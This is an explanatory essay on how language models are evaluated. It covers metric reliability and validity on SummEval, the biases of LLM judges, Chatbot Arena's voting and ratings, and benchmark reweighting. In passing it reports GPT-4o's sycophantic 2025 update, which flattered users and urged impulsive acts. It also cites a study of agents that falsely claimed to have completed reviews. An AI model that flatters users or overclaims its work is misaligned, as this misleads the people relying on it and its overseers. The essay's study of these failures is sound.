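For years, researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, a relative of BLEU that counts the word sequences a summary shares with human-written ones, even though two good summaries of the same article may choose different facts and word them differently. Some newer metrics compare meanings, as COMET does for translations, and many researchers now ask a large language model to grade the text. Summarisation is a useful case because researchers have separately measured the reliability and validity of all these kinds of metric on the same summaries.

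### MetricEval: four checks on a metric

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied the theory of psychological testing to 16 automatic metrics. Their framework, MetricEval, treats each language system as a test-taker and each article as an exam question. They tried it on SummEval, a dataset in which 17 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts had rated each of the 1,700 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence (the sentences form an organised whole), factual consistency with the article, fluency (each sentence is well written) and relevance (the summary contains the important points).

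Stability is agreement between two scorings of the same text. Xiao and colleagues ran each metric twice on every summary, averaged each system's scores within each run, and correlated the 17 systems' averages from the two runs. ROUGE is a fixed formula, like BLEU, so its correlation is 1. G-Eval, in which one of OpenAI's GPT models grades a text on one quality at a time, was less stable. Some model-based scores fell below 0.9, the usual threshold for good reliability, although GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

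Consistency across articles concerns whether a different selection of articles would have produced similar scores. The standard estimate is coefficient α:

α = J ÷ (J − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances on single articles ÷ variance of total scores)

J is the number of articles, and each variance is taken across systems. If the systems that do well on one article also do well on the others, their totals vary far more than the separate article scores do, and α approaches 1. If success on one article is unrelated to success on another, α is about 0. Versions of ROUGE that count longer word sequences had a lower α, presumably because long matches are rare and a few articles determine the result.

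For METEOR, a word-matching metric that also accepts synonyms, α was 0.966, and the systems' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.38. The standard error of one system's score is therefore 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), or about 0.07. Xiao and colleagues suggest paying little attention to gaps between systems smaller than 0.07. The threshold should be somewhat higher, since the gap between two systems has a standard error of about 0.10 if their errors are independent.

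To test construct validity, the researchers used Campbell and Fiske's design, a table that crosses several qualities with several methods of measuring them. The methods were the individual experts in one table, and the experts' combined ratings and two versions of G-Eval in another. If the ratings are valid, two experts' ratings of coherence should agree more closely than one expert's ratings of coherence and relevance. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.70 means that 85% of pairs are in the same order.

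Different experts' ratings of coherence agreed with a τ of 0.69 to 0.81. But the same expert's ratings of coherence and relevance agreed almost as well, at 0.65 to 0.71, and a statistical model of the individual ratings gave a correlation of 0.86 between the two qualities. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the experts were partly rating the same quality under two names. Systems that write coherent summaries may also be better at choosing relevant content, and ratings of 17 systems cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, a metric that agrees with these coherence ratings could just as well be measuring relevance.

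The last check is validity against the human ratings. The table shows the results for G-Eval with GPT-4.

| Quality | Agreement between two experts (τ) | G-Eval with experts, same quality | G-Eval with experts, best match among other qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.69–0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 (fluency, relevance) |
| Factual consistency | 0.68–0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 (relevance) |
| Fluency | 0.40–0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 (relevance) |
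| Relevance | 0.72–0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 (fluency) |

G-Eval's scores for coherence and fluency matched the experts' ratings of other qualities better than their ratings of the intended one. Its coherence and relevance scores also correlated 0.90 with each other. With only 17 systems, a difference of 0.10 between two values of τ could be chance, but a developer would learn little from these scores about whether a system's weakness was coherence or relevance. SummaQA, which tests whether a program can answer questions about the article from the summary, tracked factual consistency slightly less well than G-Eval did. Xiao and colleagues still prefer it as a measure of consistency because it tracked none of the other qualities.

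These results are from 2023 and cover only two old GPT models and one set of news summaries. Models have since become highly repeatable graders on some tasks, but their confusion between qualities has been more persistent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites later work in which models mixed up fluency and relevance, and applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the prompt's definition.

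That paper also found that researchers had validated model-based graders on SummEval with tasks that differed from the experts' task. The experts saw five summaries at a time and rated them on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies had models grade single summaries from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or choose between two summaries, and defined fluency differently or not at all. Because the models and the experts were judging somewhat different things, a correlation between their scores is hard to interpret.

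### How a language model judges

A language model used as a judge grades other models' outputs. Its prompt contains the original task, the answer or answers to grade, and instructions about what counts as good. The prompt may also include a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). In pointwise grading, the judge sees one answer and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Researchers turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking by counting wins or fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to the verdicts.

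*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric to test how well models help with language teaching tasks such as planning lessons. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, checks each answer against one criterion at a time and returns pass or fail. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults such as cultural insensitivity. The score is the sum of the weights for the criteria the answer meets, including any faults it has, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If a task has criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 and a fault worth −5, an answer that meets the first two criteria but has the fault scores (10 + 6 − 5) ÷ 20, or 55%.

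### Repeatability

The variation in a judge's verdicts between runs depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most likely next word, but small differences in how the provider's computers process a request can still change the result.

A language model's verdicts can be very stable when the question is clear and the model is strong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review incomplete, classifying whether the agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed to have covered everything. It judged each case eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the most common one for its case 97.7% of the time.

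Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest test of repeatability in *Reliability without Validity*, collecting about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, including models released up to April 2026. They measured repeatability for 16 of these judges at temperature 0. Test–retest reliability averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between chatbot answers, and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively right. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to judges that reason first.

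*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found much less stable verdicts. Yagubyan had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. The median was only 4% to 6%, because a few questions accounted for most of the disagreement. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so the test shows how judges behave on close calls. Leaderboards contain many close calls when the leading systems are similar.

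Even modest noise in a judge's scores can matter for a ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses the small OpenAI model GPT-4o mini as its judge. When the judge graded 200 items per task ten times, the 95% intervals for average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That was narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

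### Noise that averages out and bias that does not

Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 1,000 questions. A's answer is better on 550 and B's on 450, but B writes longer answers. The judge usually favours the better answer, but on 110 of the questions where A is better, it favours B because B's answer is longer. It therefore favours A on 440 questions and B on 560. On every question, it returns the same verdict in 98 of 100 repeats.

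In a single run, A wins about 442 questions, and random flips typically move this number by 4 or 5. If the researchers run the judge 100 times and take the majority verdict on each question, the flips disappear and A wins 440, or 44%. The correct figure is 55%, so repetition removes an error of about half a percentage point and leaves one of 11 points, enough to rank the wrong system first. Adding more questions of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around 44%. Comparing the judge with perfect human raters might not reveal the error either, since it agrees with them on 89% of questions.

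*LLMs Judging LLMs* reports that evaluations with LLM judges usually account for sampling variability but ignore uncertainty about the judge's quality. In L2-Bench's ranking, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 84.1%, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.7 points. Edgell and colleagues warn that these intervals reflect only the choice of tasks, and that judge errors or disagreement over the criteria could explain the gap.

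### Position, length and style

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that ignored order would pick the first answer half the time, and 17 of the 21 judges were less than 6 percentage points away from that. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the largest position bias, choosing one position about 69% of the time, although it also had the highest test–retest reliability, at 0.992.

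Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges. One of them was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that was 12.5 points off in Norman and colleagues' test. The results may differ because Soumik gave the judges two identical answers, which they could easily call a tie, while Norman and colleagues used answers that differed. A judge that passes the test with identical answers may still favour a position when the choice is difficult.

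Researchers can deal with position bias by randomising the order of the answers. The bias then helps each system equally often and becomes random error, which averaging reduces. Randomising doesn't correct a bias towards length or style, because these are features of the answers themselves and the bias favours the same system whatever the order.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two comparable answers. Recent results conflict. Norman and colleagues found that, for all 21 of their judges, the difference in length between two answers had a correlation below 0.011 with the verdict. Soumik had a model pad 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts, then calculated the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the padded answer minus the share in which it preferred the original.

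| Judge | Preference for padding (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.004 |

The three models that favoured padding in one study showed no length bias in the other. Soumik's experiment is better evidence about padding because it changed the length while keeping the facts the same. In natural pairs, answers that differ in length also differ in quality, which can hide the effect of length. But all of Soumik's padding came from one model, and people may pad their answers differently. The judges also did not simply reward length. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete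 version in at least 88% of cases.

Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown. Readers might also prefer it if it makes text easier to follow, but on a subsample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. The gap is large, although the human sample is tiny.

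Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites several studies that found this, and one in which judges also favoured systems trained on data from a related model. Self-preference is hard to isolate because the judge's own family may have given the better answer. Soumik found no uniform pattern of judges favouring their own model family.

Better prompts help in some settings. Soumik asked model judges to reason through a rubric before answering, showed them each pair of answers in both orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. But swapping the order and counting contradictions as ties, without the rubric, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing,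 because it replaced correct verdicts with ties. Neither method reliably removed the judges' preference for padding or markdown.

### When human raters have good reason to disagree

Researchers usually check a judge against human raters by treating the majority vote on each item as the correct answer, but many questions have no single correct one. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, can depend on the culture in which people read it, and two careful readers may disagree without either making a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls this rating indeterminacy, meaning that an item has more than one reasonable rating.

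In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to forced choice. A rater who considers both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one, and people and models may pick differently. Suppose 60 of 100 comments have a clear answer, both answers are reasonable for the other 40, and people say "no" to all 40 when forced to choose. Judge 1 gets 50 of the clear comments right and says "no" to the other 40, so it agrees with people 90% of the time. Judge 2 gets 58 of the clear comments right but says "yes" to half of the ambiguous ones, so it agrees only 78% of the time. Judge 1 would be selected under the usual check, agreement with people, even though it gets ten clear comments wrong and Judge 2 gets only two wrong.

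Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for more than one reasonable answer. They recommend letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or at least adding a "maybe" option. Unlike a majority vote, this separates real ambiguity from carelessness.

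In L2-Bench, the judge agreed with the practitioners' majority vote at 0.746 on Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), while the practitioners agreed with one another at only 0.362 on a similar scale. This gap doesn't show that the judge is better than people, because the two figures are not comparable, as Edgell and colleagues point out. A majority vote averages out individual quirks, so anyone who shares the general view will agree with the vote more than with a single rater.

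### What agreement with raters shows about usefulness

Language-model judges are cheap. Soumik's best configuration cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, so a developer could compare two versions of a system on 10,000 questions for about $10. No panel of experts could repeat that comparison after every change. Judges can also handle paraphrases that word-matching metrics miss.

Agreement can be very high on tasks with clear criteria. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models go along with requests that violate research integrity. Two language models from different companies, used as judges, gave the same verdict on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses (κ = 0.942). Three people labelled 1,000 responses by the same rules, with a κ of 0.878. Both the models and the people agreed least on requests whose purpose was disguised.

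For general chatbot answers, language models agree with people less than it may appear. In Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, the best judges matched the experts about 85% of the time, but their κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.5. The formula is κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because there are three possible verdicts. But that correction alone would lower 85% only to (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67, or about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, since the 85% excludes pairs that the experts called a tie. Soumik counted ties and found agreement of at most 71%, with a κ of 0.55.

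Agreement with people's preferences is also weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where it matched human preferences 84% of the time, about as often as the leaders. On JudgeBench it ranked 20th, picking the correct answer only 66% of the time, while the best judge did so 96% of the time. A company that chose its judge by agreement with preferences could easily end up with one that often rewards wrong answers, and its scores would be a poor guide to usefulness in medicine or programming.

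The mix of questions can inflate agreement too. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images, and found that they tended to favour the more informative answer even if it was wrong. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such cases to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance. Training a system to score well with such a judge may also raise this share, by producing more answers that sound informative but are false. A higher score from the judge would then be weak evidence that the system had become more useful to users.

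The size of a judge's score is also hard to interpret. In L2-Bench, practitioners found that the experts' reference answers met only 80.9% of the criteria, so a perfect score does not correspond to what an expert would write. On fairness, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites evidence that judges' verdicts change when a text mentions someone's identity, but found few studies of this bias.

None of this evidence includes outcomes for users. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) calls for separate evidence that a judge is useful for its task, and reports a study in which judges passed every check with identical answers but failed both strict checks of usefulness. Neither usefulness check tested whether the judges' scores predict outcomes for users. Xiao and colleagues left predictive validity out of MetricEval and asked for datasets that record systems' real-world performance. Edgell and colleagues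 did not examine whether students learn more from the higher-scoring models. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023), a review of 122 studies, separates the quality of a chatbot's replies from whether customers complete their task and how they experience the system. A judge that grades replies measures only their quality directly.

A judge's agreement with human raters does not establish that its scores predict users' success. Suppose a judge's scores correlate 0.80 with human ratings across systems, and those ratings correlate 0.50 with users' success. The judge's correlation with success must then lie within 0.80 × 0.50 ± √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.50²)), or from −0.12 to 0.92. The range is this wide because the 0.80 correlation doesn't show whether the judge captures the part of the ratings that is related to users' success.

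## Users' votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena tries to measure usefulness by asking users which of two answers they prefer. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation, then votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Unlike the raters of translations and news summaries, these users wrote the prompt themselves and know what they wanted.

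Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its first nine months. The operator is now a company, renamed from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab used the leaderboard and that paid evaluations brought in $100 million a year, so Arena's income probably depends in part on developers whose models it ranks. In October, the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍* that a new investment valued the company at $3.1 billion.

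### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it met. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, so A should win 1 ÷ 1.56, or about 64% of comparisons. With a 10-point lead, A should win only 51%. A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula also applies to pairs of models that users have never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A beats C 76% of the time. The prediction assumes that a single scale can describe everyone's preferences, and it will be wrong if C is strong at exactly the tasks where A is weak.

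Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted win rates between models unchanged, so a rating of 1,400 does not measure absolute usefulness, such as how many users got an answer they could use.

The ratings can rank models very reliably, because careless clicks and personal quirks average out. For two evenly matched models, 1,000 votes give a win rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating gap is about 11 points. With 10,000 votes, it falls to about 3.5 points. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also describes filters for voters who seem to choose arbitrarily and for prompts that ask a model its name, and a limit on repeated prompts that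 removes about 10% of votes. The top of the ranking can still be fragile. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites work by Huang and others in which removing a handful of votes changed which model came first.

Chen and colleagues tested whether votes are stable over time, using 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Individual voters became harsher, and the rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

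This supports the order claim, at least on reliability, but is a problem for the gain claim. The average model on the site in August 2024 was rated about 220 points above the average model of May 2023, and would be expected to win about 78% of comparisons with it. The newer models were presumably more useful, but users didn't reject answers less often. "Both are bad" votes made up 20.6% of votes across the site, compared with 19.4% at the start.

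### Who votes, and about what

Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models, and warned that prompts typed into a chat page may not resemble professional use. In their data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, while languages such as Russian, Spanish and Japanese each made up less than 2%. If a model's win rate in a language with 2% of the votes fell from 50% to 30%, its overall win rate would drop by only 0.4 percentage points, or about 3 rating points, so the overall rating can't support the distribution claim.

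The gap between two models also depends on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Arena classifies only 5.5% of prompts as expert-level. Since November 2025 it has published separate leaderboards for these prompts and for eight occupational fields, which should suit a lawyer or a programmer better than the overall table. However, a leaderboard based on 5.5% of the votes has confidence intervals about four times as wide as those in the overall table.

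Voters also miss errors. Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of comparisons again, without knowing which model was which, and to check facts with a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each comparison. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76.3% of the users' votes, but in 82.5% of one student's and 89.4% of the other's. On the Arena scale, these shares correspond to leads of about 200, 270 and 370 points. Users still ranked the two models correctly because the gap between them was large. When models are closer, one whose mistakes are hard to spot could outrank a more accurate one.

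### Length and formatting

Model judges often favour longer or more heavily formatted answers, and human voters seem to do the same. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people rate deliberately flawed answers, and those with factual errors were rated more favourably than those that were too short or ungrammatical. LMSYS, which founded the Arena, asked in *Does style matter?* (2024) why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

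A method called style control adjusts Chatbot Arena's ratings for the length and formatting of answers. For each vote, it divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, and does the same for headings, bold text and lists. It adds these four numbers to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how much each feature raises the chance of winning, and what ratings the models would have if their answers did not differ in these features. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a typical advantage in length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to about 56%.

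The table shows some models' ranks before and after the correction.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The correction left the leader in place, but it would have reversed the choice between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini for hard questions. It is less clear which ranking is better evidence of usefulness. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and more accurate, so correcting for length can take away deserved credit. Lists may also help the reader. The correction removes both good and bad qualities that accompany length, and it misses any stylistic trick outside the four features. Arena later added a control for positive tone, with the similar caveat that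 good answers may tend to sound positive. In August 2025, it returned to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings on its search leaderboard because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

### Private testing and selective reporting

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and decide afterwards which one to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

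Picking the best of many variants raises a score in two ways, which have different implications for validity. The first is through luck. If a developer submits 27 identical copies and each rating has a standard error of 11 points, the highest-rated copy will on average be rated about 22 points above its true rating. The second is through real differences between variants, which let the developer pick the one that Arena's voters like most.

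The size of the advantage is disputed. In simulations, Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points with 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points with 20 variants in another. These figures would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and estimates the effect at 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation for luck alone gives about 14 points, so LMArena's figure is plausible for identical variants.

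Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap. A 17-point gap is well within chance, so chance can move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

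Fresh votes after release gradually remove the part due to luck, but not the part due to selection. LMArena defends selection by arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence assumes that the version voters prefer is the most useful one.

The researchers also complained that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the prompts and votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to 500 Arena prompts, and LMArena rightly notes that this isn't the same as human votes. The experiment is still a reason for caution about the gain claim, since one score more than doubled without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

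Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in force since April 2026, a score based on votes cast before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers who want a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will publish. They may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like.

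### Approval in the moment and benefit later

A vote records what someone thinks of an answer shortly after reading it. Suppose a person asks about leaving a job to open a café, and one answer praises the plan while the other points out that the savings would last only four months. The first answer may well win the vote, and the person might not know for a year which one was more useful.

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but users in A/B tests liked it and the company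 went ahead. OpenAI blamed its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in training. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), conceded that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Thumbs-up reactions, like Arena votes, measure immediate approval. Reiter recommends A/B tests as one way to measure real-world impact, and the design was sound in this case, but the test measured the wrong outcome, users' immediate reactions instead of any later benefit. Users' complaints, which are also a kind of preference, exposed the problem within days. Slower harms, such as a bad financial decision that a chatbot encouraged, might never show up in complaints.

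Arena has argued that it is good when its data help developers fit models to millions of people's preferences. This argument is reasonable where users can judge the result themselves, as when they decide whether a poem suits a birthday card. It is much less convincing for a diagnosis or a tax question, where people ask because they don't know the answer.

In June 2026 Arena began to supplement votes with data on users' behaviour. Its Agent Arena ranks models on longer tasks by signals such as whether users download the files, retry or express disapproval. These signals are closer to usefulness than votes are, but they also need validation. Until September, the steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes and earned none if it got everything right the first time. Arena then revised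 the score to cover every turn it could judge.

### Reweighting benchmarks to predict preferences

Collecting votes is slow, so a benchmark with fixed questions that predicted them would be valuable. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried to build one by changing how much each existing question counts. An ordinary benchmark gives all questions equal weight. Their method, BenchAlign, learns a weight for each question from pairs of models whose order of preference is known. For each pair, it computes a penalty:

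penalty = ln(1 + e^−(score of preferred model − score of other model))

Suppose model X answers questions 1 and 2 correctly, model Y answers only question 3 correctly, and people prefer Y. If each question has a weight of 1, X scores 2 and Y scores 1, and the penalty is 1.31. If the questions instead have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 1, X scores 0.5 and Y scores 1, and the penalty falls to 0.47. The program adjusts all the weights to minimize the total penalty.

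The researchers had answers from 4,364 models to about 21,000 questions in five benchmarks. They had no human preferences for that many models, so they simulated these preferences with reward models, programs trained to predict how highly people or another language model would rate an answer. The reward models scored each language model's answers to a sixth benchmark, IFEval, and these scores determined the target ranking. BenchAlign learned its weights from smaller models. The table shows how well the resulting scores ranked unseen models with at least 70 billion parameters, measured by rank correlation with the target.

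| Target (reward model) | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The first column is evidence against the order claim. Among these large models, the usual average over all questions barely predicted which ones the reward models preferred. Weighting the questions differently recovered much of the missing information, so it was already in the answers. But the first two rows both concern helpfulness, and their results differ greatly depending on which reward model defines it. At least one of these two reward models is probably a poor measure of what people find helpful.

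The method also needs data on around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. In hindsight, 20 well-chosen models would have been enough, but the researchers found no way to identify them in advance. They also acknowledge that anyone who already has a trustworthy ranking may not need a new benchmark.

Even perfect predictions from BenchAlign would establish criterion validity only for preferences. If the target came from Arena's votes, the learned weights would favour models with the traits voters like, including long, neatly formatted answers. A question can get a high weight because popular models tend to answer it correctly, even if it has nothing to do with helpfulness. The formula also allows negative weights, so a model could raise its score by answering incorrectly. Because BenchAlign learns from differences between existing models, its success doesn't show that training a model to answer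 the heavily weighted questions would make people prefer it.

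## General leaderboards and whether model rankings carry over

Few people need a language model for exactly the tasks in a benchmark. An insurance company that wants help with letters to customers may consult a general leaderboard, which combines results on science questions, programming, long documents and other tasks. The company may then assume that the top model will also write the best letters. This assumption is the order claim in its broadest form, because it extends a ranking on one set of tasks to untested tasks.

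### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, though he agrees that they invite gaming, reinforce biases and give a distorted picture of what models can do. Competition over benchmark scores still drove a decade of progress in image recognition. Hardt's explanation is that absolute scores change from one dataset to the next, even between similar ones, while the order of the models mostly stays the same. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

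The evidence comes mainly from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the central benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set built by repeating the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but models that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too. On another version of the new set, where scores hardly fell, none of the 13 leading models moved more than one place in the ranking.

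Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size of 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each. They excluded ImageNet's categories and took pictures from a huge web crawl. A program assigned each picture to a category by comparing its caption with dictionary definitions, and nobody corrected the mistakes. The two datasets differ so much that a neural network correctly classified which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

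The researchers then trained nine landmark neural network designs from scratch on the new pictures, giving each the same tuning budget. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but only from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as the worst on both datasets. Across all nine designs, such accuracy ratios had a correlation of 0.99 between the datasets. The level claim therefore fails badly here, but the order claim and a relative form of the gain claim both hold.

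The result is less informative for someone choosing a language model. Salaudeen and Hardt picked designs that marked milestones over a decade, so most of the differences between them were large. When they repeated the comparison on a smaller set of images, the margins of error overlapped for most of the best designs. They also trained every network on the same images, so they compared model designs, whereas a buyer compares finished products. They warn against extending their findings to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring what a particular model can do.

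### Models that have practised for the test

Developers train language models on different and mostly undisclosed collections of text, some of which contain many more exam-style questions than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, because a developer who never sees the test questions can still train on similar ones. They argue that one family of models may look better than another only because it was trained on more of these questions.

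Rankings can differ even between benchmarks for the same skill. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, ranked open models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, and got inconsistent orders. The rankings on GSM8K and a variant in a similar format agreed well, so they partly reflected how well models handled that format.

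Rewording the test items can have a similar effect. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find similar texts. It altered the length, style or language of the test items and ranked the models again. About 78% of pairs of models stayed in the same order on English data (Kendall's τ = 0.555), and about 88% did on multilingual data (τ = 0.761). Rankings from repeated runs of the same kind of alteration were more similar to each other, so random variation in the rewriting was not the main cause of the changes.

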